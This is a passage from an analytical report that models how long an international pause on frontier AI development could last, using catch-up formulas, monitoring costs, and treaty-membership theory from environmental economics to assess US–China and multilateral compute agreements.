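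(1/s) × ln(1 + sG/a) months.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the source of the inputs, estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both estimates fit the formula with a gap of 1 unit, s = 0.132 and a = 0.034. Before the halt, the laggard advances by 0.166 units a month, so it is six months behind. After the halt, it closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months but takes another six to close the rest, because it has less and less left to copy.

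A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that about 80 percent of the laggard's progress comes from diffusion. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Gan infers these shares from estimates of the lead and the catch-up time rather than measuring them directly.

### The window during a pause

If both states halt, the gap between them stays the same while their chips accumulate. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power doubles the pace of research. The laggard's own research would therefore run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Doubling a in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. The full model, in which research also speeds up during the breakout itself,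 gives slightly longer times:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. Each state gets a payoff of 1.0 from an open race, so neither would pay for the monitoring needed at month 24. The most monitoring they would pay for is just enough to deter a breakout when the window is 6.9 months long. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that no agreement that both states would sign can deter a breakout.

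Someone who watched only the two countries' AI models would see no change over those 19 months. A fixed deadline for inspectors can also become too slow without anyone noticing. Suppose the agreement requires them to discover a breakout within a year, which is fast enough at the start. If the laggard breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the laggard overtook the leader more than a month before they discovered the breakout.

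### What moves the date

The result of 18.9 months depends on inputs that Gan chose. Changing one at a time gives these dates for a 36-month pause:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
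| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts | 19.1 |
| The leader holds 45 percent of strategic control | 25.7 |
| The leader holds 55 percent | 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when the remaining pause becomes shorter than the catch-up time. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.

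Unequal stakes change how long the agreement lasts by changing the incentives of the laggard, which has the shorter window after the first day. If the leader holds only 45 percent of control, the laggard is less tempted to break out, so the agreement lasts longer.

Computing power is probably growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of hardware data from late 2026, puts the doubling time of newly sold capacity at nine months. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock doubled every nine months, a rough recalculation of Gan's model moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 27. However, a breakout might well use one large site, and Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.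 Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a cluster and using it.

Slower growth only delays the problem, because the catch-up time eventually falls towards zero as long as the stock keeps growing. This matters most for a halt that might last decades, like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

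### Why near equals may never start

A laggard that learns mostly from the leader slows down as it approaches a halted frontier. One that relies on its own research does not slow down, and it benefits from every additional chip. Gan shows what follows if the laggard stays six months behind but does more of its own research:

| Progress that comes from diffusion | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
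|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| none | 0.71 | 6.0 | never holds |
| none | 1.00 | 4.4 | never holds |

In the last two rows, the window is shorter than 6.9 months on the first day, so deterrence already costs more than the states will pay. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the baseline laggard. If monitoring cost half as much as in the baseline, a window of 3.45 months would be long enough, and even a leader and laggard with equal computing power could start an agreement. Cheaper monitoring prolongs agreements between unequal states and can make an agreement possible between near equals.

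The baseline laggard does as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's chips would allow. China seems to have a much larger share. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If Chinese developers used their chips as productively as American ones, their own research would run at about 37 percent of the American pace. That falls between the second and third rows of the table, where the agreement lasts between 2.5 and 8 months.

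When the two states are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. Suppose that it must equal the progress a state makes in the first L months of full-speed development. In month d of the pause, a cheater with the same computing power as its rival gains that lead in

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(L/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)] months.

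If twelve months of progress are decisive (L = 12), the window for responding shrinks from 12 months at the start to 7.0 months after a year, and the agreement holds until month 12.4. The agreement holds until month 5.7 if nine months of progress are decisive, and until month 22.8 if eighteen are needed. If six months are enough, the agreement never starts.

Plan A would deliberately make the two countries more alike. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from a research group that broadly supports the plan, notes that by 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent, and both would have access to the same published algorithms. With those shares, Gan's formulas give China a catch-up time of about 5.7 months even if it were still six months behind, which is too short for an agreement at the baseline price.

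### When a race would be almost certainly fatal

The game assumes that a mutual race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. In the scenario on which Gan bases the catch-up model, the risk is 80 percent if both sides race from the start, and 2.3 percent if they pause for 36 months first. An 80 percent risk removes the threat that deters a breakout. A leader that restarts recovers half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, but the leader has only a 20 percent chance of surviving to use it, so the expected benefit is 0.4. This is less than the 0.6 that restarting takes off the leader's payoff compared with waiting, even before counting the added danger. The laggard therefore knows that the leader would let it go ahead.

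Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, the leader would be willing to restart the race, so its threat to do so becomes credible. From month 10.4, the response window is too short for deterrence to work. On these figures, deterrence can support the agreement for only about four months. Before month 6.1, the states would need some other reason to comply, such as trade penalties or the threat of sabotage.

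The danger itself may give governments a reason to keep the agreement. With Gan's values, a state that expects a 2.3 percent risk from the pause gains from a breakout only if it thinks racing alone carries a risk below about 29 percent. A government that thought any race to superintelligence would probably end in disaster would keep the agreement without being threatened. The opening date is a problem for governments that fear a mutual race but consider their own secret project fairly safe.

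Lower risks do not make the agreement last longer. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25 percent risk, a mutual race carries 28 percent. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but cooperation prevents less harm, so the states will pay for less monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1 at the baseline price of monitoring and until month 5.3 at half that price.

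### Safety research as a term of the agreement

Gan suggests that an agreement could last longer if it required both states to do the same amount of safety research. In the model, the laggard otherwise accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the laggard matches the leader, the risk after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

Gan applies the same proportional cut to p0 in the game, lowering it from 0.10 to 0.068. C then rises from 2.5 to 2.6 while the payoffs from racing stay the same, so a breakout becomes less tempting and the states will pay for more monitoring. A window of 5.4 months is now enough, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Each percentage point taken off p0 adds about two months. Verifying the research would add to the cost of monitoring, and an increase of more than 27 percent would erase the gain.

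If AI takes 36 months rather than 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts, matched research matters more. In that case, a three-year pause leaves a 10.3 percent risk, most of it from the laggard's less careful programme, and matched research reduces the risk to 1.5 percent.

These low risks depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's from causing harm. If each country's development stays dangerous until that country finishes, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. It proposes that American companies publish whatever they produce with the computing power reserved for safety, so that a company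 secretly using that power to work on capabilities would mostly help its competitors. Two rival states could adopt the same rule, but it would spread any useful advance to both.

### What counts as a decisive breakout

The game treats a state as having lost its strategic position once a rival passes its frozen capability level. Gan's simulation does not support this. If the laggard breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the laggard moves ahead, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. The laggard falls behind again because it no longer has anyone to learn from and its own research is much slower. If only reaching expert-level AI first were decisive, the laggard's breakout would fail. The 18.9-month date applies where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it for a cyberattack.

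Gan derives only the laggard's window and sets the leader's at a constant 12 months, although a leader's secret project would also benefit from more chips. If 12 months of full-speed progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, its window would shrink faster than the laggard's, and the agreement would end at month 12.4. If the leader had to complete the whole 18-month development period, the agreement would still end at month 18.9.

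The calculation also treats each review date separately, and the value of cooperating, C, assumes that the pause will run to its end. If two governments could both calculate that their agreement would fail in month 19, they would value it less in month 12 and might abandon it sooner. But governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it. The model includes neither effect. It also leaves out the possibility that the agreement could slow investment in chips if companies had less use for them.

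### Terms that could keep the window open

The simplest remedy is a detection standard that tightens on a fixed schedule. In the baseline, monitoring would have to produce findings about 70 percent more often at month 18 than at the start. Gan's modelling covers this remedy, which works only until its cost exceeds the gain from cooperating. Regular reviews help only if the parties have agreed what to do with the results, and *AI 2040* criticises Plan A for having no such procedure.

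A planned restart limits how long a breakout can go unanswered. In Gan's catch-up model, a pause of 12 months or less never gives the laggard time to overtake a leader that restarts on schedule. A pause of up to about 26 months could also hold at the baseline price, because monitoring would deter a breakout until month 18.9, and after that the laggard would have too little time left to overtake. But the game leaves out the value of a head start when both sides resume development. A shorter pause also gives up some safety, since the simulated risk is 7 percent after two years of pausing and 2.3 percent after three. No one has modelled a series of short pauses with periods of development between them.

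A limit on the stock of chips addresses the cause directly. If the stock stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months and the agreement in Gan's model would have no closing date, although better algorithms could still shorten the window. A partial limit would help in proportion. If computing power doubled each year, a rough recalculation puts the closing date at about month 35. By Forethought's account, Plan A lets computing power grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, so most of the growth would happen before the full pause began in 2035.

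Forethought thinks this accumulation could make a collapse much worse. It expects total computing power to rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have lasted a year without the deal could therefore last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes a smaller effect, in which ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast. A hundredfold increase would still cut the laggard's catch-up time from 12 months to about 2.5.

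A reader's reply to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that chips are not the only input and that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a state has. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, adds that the danger may depend less on speed than on how much people know about controlling AI when the acceleration begins, and that this knowledge should improve during a pause. This is a good reason to doubt that more chips always make a collapse more dangerous, but states would still have less time to respond.

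The plan's supporters have reasons to let the stock of chips grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak to secret projects. Extra computing power also lets developers use safer but less efficient designs. Forethought accepts both points but would still start by freezing hardware and improving software slowly, because it is far easier for governments to add chips later than to persuade owners to destroy them.

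More chips also make inspection harder. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors must account for 99 percent of the world's chips if there are 10 million, but 99.99 percent if there are 1 billion. The co-author also says that inspection gets harder as the stock grows, and reports a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring stays fixed throughout the pause. If it rises with the number of chips, the agreement would end before month 18.9.

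A freeze on new chips would leave existing ones available for a breakout, so *AI breakout time* argues that an effective pause must control those as well. Governments would also have to agree on how to divide any limit among themselves. The review expects that, for the related limit on robots in Plan A, a cap per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a cap based on current numbers. The positions would probably be reversed for chips, since most are in the United States.

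If the deal collapses, Plan A calls for destroying the extra data centres and returning both countries to small reserves set aside in advance. If this worked, a country that broke out of the deal would no longer benefit from years of accumulated chips. Forethought doubts that the victim of a violation would carry it out. Destroying the violator's machines would mean losing its own, and both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its computing power would fall from about half of the American total to a tenth. No published model of the agreement game includes the victim's choice of whether to destroy the data centres. The victim might well face that choice, since the plan's co-author reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down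 or seriously deteriorating within ten years.

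## Agreements among many states: who joins and who stays out

An agreement between the United States and China alone would also last only until a third state caught up, so a long halt needs more members. But other states can stay out. A state that does so breaks no promise, remains free to race and still benefits from the safety that members create by holding back. Economists call this free riding.

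Researchers have published very few models of AI agreements among more than two states. The recent models by Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, Roussel and colleagues, and Aarne and Petrie all have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race among any number of companies, but it includes no treaty, and a company that cuts corners risks only its own winnings. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as a dilemma with many players, in which any player can raise the risk for all. Its players include companies as well as states, and it offers a hypothesis about whether cooperation can last.

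None of these models covers which states would join a compute agreement. The theory has to come from research on environmental treaties, whose membership economists have studied since the early 1990s.

### Three stages and two tests

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, divides the making of a treaty into three stages:

1. Each state decides alone whether to join.
2. The members choose together whether to restrain, so as to maximise their combined payoff.
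3. Each outsider chooses alone what is best for itself.

States can work out what will happen in the later stages, so they take it into account when they decide whether to join.

An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests to work on price-fixing cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) was among the first papers to use them to study treaties.

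The three-stage game assumes that members keep their promises and that everyone can see what everyone else does. Barrett argues that this assumption usually makes little difference, because the worst a member can do to the others is act as if it had left. A treaty that deters states from leaving therefore deters them from cheating too. This argument does not apply to a compute agreement, where a state could sign and then race in secret. The results below show how many states would join if monitoring worked perfectly.

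### Why only three of ten states join

Suppose each of ten states can restrain or race. A state that restrains makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to every state, including itself, and gives up 2.5 by not racing. When z states restrain, each of them gets z − 2.5 and each racing state gets z. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because each state would get 7.5 if all restrained and 0 if all raced, yet each gains 1.5 by racing whatever the others do. A state that races keeps the 2.5 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own restraint.

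An agreement with two members achieves nothing, because each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by restraining, so they race. From three members upwards, restraint pays for the members as a group:

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
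| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | – | – |

Only the agreement with three members restrains anyone and passes both tests. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would lose its gain of 0.5. If one member left an agreement of four, the other three would keep restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 3 instead of 1.5. The ten states together gain 22.5 from the three-member agreement, out of a possible 75.

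The model does not determine which three states join. Each would rather stay out and get a payoff of 3 than join and get 0.5, but if too few states join, an outsider does better by joining. As Barrett notes, deciding whether to join is a game of Chicken, even though deciding whether to restrain is a prisoner's dilemma.

In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. Changing only the cost gives these results:

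| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all ten restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only when there is hardly anything to gain. Barrett concludes more generally that self-enforcing treaties achieve the least when the world most needs cooperation.

Repeating the game does not help, even if states are very patient. In Barrett's many-player version of the penance described earlier, a violator restrains for a period while its victims race. If all ten states belonged to an agreement and one violated it, the other nine would each get only 1 during the penance, compared with 7.5 if they forgave the violator at once. They would forgive it, so the threat would deter no one. In an agreement of three, the victims would each get 1 from the penance and 0.5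 from forgiveness, so they would punish the violator.

The number three also appears in models where states choose how far to restrain themselves. In one example from Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), the cost of restraint rises with its square, and each member goes one step further for every other member. With m members, a state that leaves gains (m − 1)²/2, in a suitable unit, by restraining itself less. But each of the m − 1 remaining members then relaxes by one step, so the leaver loses m − 1. A state therefore stays only if m is at most 3, however large the costs and benefits are. Grabisch and colleagues report that similar models give at most four members.

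Real treaties are often much larger. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Harstad notes that economists call the contrast a paradox. This may be partly because treaties that require little of their members attract more of them. That would not help a compute agreement, which has to require a great deal of any state with a major AI programme.

Another possible explanation is that states look further ahead than the two tests assume. In the example, a member of a six-state agreement gets 3.5. If it expected two others to follow it out, leaving three members, it would expect to get only 3 by leaving, so it would stay. An agreement of nine is stable for the same reason, because one departure would reduce it to six, but an agreement of ten is not, because the other nine would stay. Some economists assume that any departure destroys the agreement, in which case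 every state joins. The size of an agreement therefore depends heavily on what its members expect to happen after the first exit.

### When everyone's restraint is needed

In the example so far, each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. Now suppose a single racing state is enough to cause the catastrophe. Restraint by all ten is still worth 10 to each state, but restraint by nine is worth nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

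A state can no longer free ride, because racing destroys the safety it hoped to enjoy. A state that races gets 0 whatever the others do, while a state that restrains gets 7.5 if the other nine also restrain and −2.5 if any of them races. The ten states are in a stag hunt, in which everyone restrains or nobody does. An agreement among all ten is internally stable, and its main purpose is to assure each state that the others are taking part.

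That assurance is harder to give to ten states than to two. A state should restrain itself if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that all the others will, since it risks 2.5 for a benefit of 10. With one partner, it needs to think that partner is at least 25 percent likely to show restraint. With nine partners who decide independently, it needs to think each is at least about 86 percent likely to do so.

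Some states may also be unwilling whatever the others do, for instance because they think AI is harmless. If each state has an independent 5 percent chance of being unwilling, the chance that all are willing is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each state:

| States whose restraint is needed | All are willing | At most one is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
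| 20 | 36% | 74% |

Ten states that are each 95 percent reliable thus fail as a group about four times in ten. If each state instead had a 15 percent chance of being unwilling, a willing state would see only a 23 percent chance that its nine partners were all willing. It needs 25 percent, so even the willing states would race. The odds would be better if states tended to change their minds together, as they might if they relied on the same evidence about the danger.

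States can strengthen a weakest-link agreement by deciding in advance how they will respond to a departure. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, gives an example in which six players have €40 each and must contribute €120 between them, or all will probably lose what they have left. Under a treaty, each contributes €20. If one player withdrew, the other five would reduce their joint contribution to €84, leaving the sixth to pay the remaining €36. The sixth player would then keep €4 instead of the €20 it would keep as a member, so nobody withdraws. The response is credible because the five are better off reducing their contribution than paying the missing share themselves.

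### Which structure fits AI

The answer depends partly on how dangerous each separate AI project is. Suppose every racing state has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe. One state's restraint then reduces the total risk by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Risk from each racing state | If the other nine restrain | If the other nine race |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
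| 20% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.1 |

When each project carries a small risk, the risks nearly add up, so a state's restraint is worth about the same whatever the others do. Governments that see the danger this way are closer to the first example and its free riding. Governments that expect any uncontrolled project to end in disaster are close to a weakest-link problem, because a state's restraint then achieves a great deal if everyone else restrains and almost nothing if they don't.

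In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the people behind a proposed treaty to halt superintelligence argues, like Katzke and Futerman, that a superintelligence its owner cannot control would destroy the owner as well. If every capable government believed this, joining would be a coordination problem. But a government that believed it could control its own system would be tempted to stay out and race while the others held back.

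The number of states whose restraint matters is also small at present. Most countries could not train a frontier model, so their restraint adds almost nothing to anyone's safety. The relevant number is closer to the top of the earlier table than to the bottom, and far below the roughly 200 countries that a climate treaty has to cover. Gan cites older research that found cooperation between rivals easier when the players are few and have a large shared stake.

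This number may grow during a long halt. Scher and colleagues warn that chips could spread and supply bottlenecks could loosen. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs. Meanwhile, a state well behind the frontier can free ride safely, because the members' restraint protects it and its own AI programme is not yet dangerous. By the time its programme becomes dangerous, the state has nearly caught up, so it has less to gain from joining than it would have had at the start.

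### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states ratify them. If the treaty in the first ten-state example required all ten to ratify, a state that stayed out would get 0 instead of 9, so it would do better to join and get 7.5.

But the other nine may not stick to the clause. If the tenth state refused, they would get 6.5 each by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up. The tenth state therefore expects them to go ahead, and stays out. When the benefits of each state's restraint simply add up, the only credible minimum is three, the number that would have joined without a clause. Barrett observes that most treaties have more parties than their clause requires, and suggests that the clause usually helps states coordinate rather than deterring free riders.

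In a weakest-link problem, the states need to coordinate. No state has to stop racing until all the necessary states have signed, so none risks stopping alone. If ten states are needed, the threat to call off the agreement if one refuses to sign is credible, because the other nine would only lose by going ahead without it.

But the clause gives every required state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them still have not. A state that knows its signature is essential can also hold out for concessions, even if it wants the agreement. If the members had another way to stop a single state that refused, the clause could require only nine of the ten, and the chance of success would rise from 60 to 91 percent.

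### Trade penalties and clubs

Members can also penalize states that stay out. In the first example, a state gains 1.5 by staying out of any agreement that would continue without it, so a penalty larger than 1.5 would bring in all ten states. Grabisch and colleagues similarly find, in a model where countries join and leave one at a time, that making countries pay to leave an agreement can enlarge it.

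Penalties usually become heavier as membership grows, because an outsider loses access to more markets. Suppose each member can reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. An agreement of four states would then shrink to three, while one of six would grow to include all ten. The early members are therefore the hardest to recruit. The United States and China have such large economies that the two of them joining might be enough to pass this tipping point.

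In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. In his model, only weak agreements were stable without penalties, but small penalties sustained a large club that cut emissions deeply.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which nearly every country has joined, restricts trade between members and outsiders. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restriction, and only 37 countries ended up committed to emissions cuts. Barrett warns against crediting the whole difference to trade measures. A ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was so valuable compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. The trade measures were used for the easier task of keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty, while payments helped bring in poorer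 countries.

A compute agreement would resemble the Montreal case if the leading states were already convinced of the danger. A threat to restrict trade with a small state is also more credible than the same threat against China, since the members would lose much less trade by carrying it out. But a government that expected AI to transform its economy or its military position might accept ordinary tariffs and stay out.

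### Control of the chip supply

Withholding AI chips could work where tariffs fail, because it makes racing less rewarding. The 2.5 in the example is what a state gives up by not racing. If losing access to advanced chips reduced the value of an outsider's project to less than 1, the outsider would have no reason to race, even without joining the agreement.

Few firms make advanced chips, and suppliers can deny the chips to particular buyers, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Climate treaties have no equivalent, because no group of countries can switch off another country's emissions.

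*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a "club approach" that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would give only participating states access to cutting-edge chips. According to the paper, the policy could harm the American chip industry, and it works only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in hardware. Acting alone would push risky projects into countries with less scrutiny, much as factories might have moved to avoid the ozone treaty.

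Chip suppliers also face a weakest-link problem. Taiwan and the Netherlands control essential steps in chip production, but withholding chips from states outside the agreement fails if another producer can supply them. A supplier that stayed out could charge high prices as other sources closed. The main suppliers therefore have to be among the first members, and they can ask for something in return for joining.

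In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews this and similar plans and concludes that they depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. A club that only refuses to sell chips needs less of this technology than one that lets members have chips and checks how they use them.

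### Offering access to benefits

The members could instead reward states for joining. If the three members in the first example paid the other seven 1.5 each, the payment would just cover what each state gives up by joining. The three would spend 3.5 each and gain 7 each from the additional restraint, leaving them with 4 instead of 0.5. But a state that receives a payment ends up with 9, so each of the three would prefer to be one of the paid states, and the arrangement holds only if something else keeps them in.

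Harstad reports that research on such payments is mixed. They may be necessary when countries differ greatly, but they can also make matters worse, because a state that expects a reward for giving up an AI programme has a reason to start one.

Access to AI services avoids some of these problems because members can reserve it for each other. They can't stop an outsider from benefiting from the safety that an agreement brings, but they can deny it the use of their data centres and their best permitted models. If that access were worth more than 1.5 to each state and cost little to provide, all ten would join without any state needing to pay the others.

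The offer's value to a state depends on its ambitions in AI. Chatham House (2026) observes that the "middle powers", influential countries less powerful than the United States and China, are betting on AI development for growth, and that Britain has put innovation ahead of regulation to keep its position. Access could satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it would be worth less to one that wants a leading AI industry, which the agreement would forbid.

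### The coalition in the November 2025 draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses nearly all these devices. It provides for security guarantees, access to infrastructure, sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt the projects of states that refused to join.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the risks. That is plausible if any single project could cause the catastrophe, because a government that understood this would see that its own project put it in danger. If each project adds only a little danger, a government that understands the risk can still be tempted to free ride. It would value other governments' restraint more, but could decide that its own restraint would reduce the danger too little to be worth the sacrifice.

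The draft does not depend entirely on persuasion, because Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or hold them back. If they are right, the agreement needs far fewer willing states. If each state has a 5 percent chance of being unwilling, as above, two necessary members would both be willing 90 percent of the time. Adding three indispensable chip suppliers would lower this to 77 percent, still well above the 60 percent for ten states.

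Such a coalition could bring its agreement into force once the United States, China and the main suppliers had signed, and recruit other states later. Few states would have a veto, and neither leading power would have to stop before the other. The suppliers' signatures would also give the coalition its strongest means of pressure from the first day.

Most of the remaining states would give up little under the ban on large training runs, because they have no prospect of carrying one out. The rule against keeping more than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored site would affect many more of them, because universities and ordinary companies own clusters of that size. For these states, the terms of access to monitored data centres could matter more than the threat of sanctions.

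The draft also has to balance speed against fairness. It lets only a few parties change the agreement so that the coalition can react quickly, but allows the executive council to admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. A middle power that joined without a council seat would be accepting limits that the United States and China could later tighten without its consent. A seat might persuade it to join, but each new seat would make it harder to adjust the limits as algorithms improve.

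## When nobody knows where the danger begins

The council in the 2025 draft could adjust the limits on computing power, but nobody knows how much is too much. Climate negotiators have long had a similar problem. In 1992 they agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett, whose 2013 paper on climate catastrophes supplied the six-player example in the previous section, worked out how this kind of uncertainty affects a treaty.

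### When the threshold is known

Barrett's model has N identical countries. Each chooses how far to cut its emissions, q, and all the cuts together add up to Q. If Q falls short of a threshold Q₀, a catastrophe costs every country X. A country's payoff is

- bQ − cq²/2 if Q ≥ Q₀
- bQ − cq²/2 − X if Q < Q₀

Here b is what each country gains from every unit of cuts, since slower warming is worth having even without a catastrophe. The term cq²/2 is the cost of a country's own cuts. (These letters are unrelated to those in other models.)

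In Barrett's example, N = 20, b = c = 1 and Q₀ = 600. To reach the threshold, each country must cut 30 units, for a payoff of 600 − 450 = 150. If the countries worked together but let the catastrophe happen, each would cut 20 units and get 200 − X. The group therefore gains from avoiding the catastrophe if X exceeds 50.

A single country acting only in its own interest would cut just 1 unit. It would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5, but the total would fall to 571 and the catastrophe would follow. If X is at least 420.5, no country gains by doing this, and a treaty among all twenty is self-enforcing. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." The countries are then in a stag hunt, because there is also an equilibrium in which each cuts 1 unit and the catastrophe happens. The treaty only has to coordinate them on the better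 outcome.

If X is between 50 and 420.5, the countries want to avoid the catastrophe together, but each would rather leave the work to the others. With these numbers, no self-enforcing treaty avoids the catastrophe. This range exists only because cuts also do some good short of the threshold. If b were zero, countries could coordinate whenever avoiding the catastrophe was worth the cost. A positive b makes leaving more attractive, because a country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. Similarly, a compute agreement could be harder to sustain if partial restraint also made AI somewhat safer.

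Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes none of this as long as countries care only about average outcomes. A loss that is equally likely to be 400 or 600 has the same effect as a loss known to be 500.

### Why an uncertain threshold weakens the deterrent

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. With a known threshold, a country that cuts one unit too few causes the whole catastrophe. If the range is 100 units wide, the missing unit raises the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The country saves the full cost of that unit, while all twenty countries share the added risk. Unless the range is very narrow, it does its part in removing the risk entirely only if

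X ≥ (Qmax − Qmin)(cQmax/N − b).

For the same twenty countries, Barrett's equations give these minimum losses:

| Where the threshold lies | Loss at which the group wants to remove all risk | Loss at which each country would do its share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

The paper's own table has different figures in several places. For the range from 590 to 610, its last-column figure is 8,703, which does not match the paper's formula for a country's best choice. In both versions, uncertainty barely changes what the countries want as a group but greatly raises the loss needed to make each of them act. Barrett concludes that an uncertain threshold can make countries want to cut more than a known one would, yet lead them to cut less.

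The same change appears in a small example of a compute agreement between two states. Each state can devote up to 80 units of computing power to advanced AI and gains 1 from every unit it uses. If their combined use passes a danger point, a catastrophe occurs and each loses 60. They agree on the highest limit that is certainly safe, and a state that races uses all 80 units.

| Where the danger begins | Limit for each state | T | C | R | S | Game |
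|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 75 to 125 | 37.5 | 29 | 37.5 | 20 | −13.5 | Stag hunt |
| 50 to 150 | 25 | 47 | 25 | 20 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |

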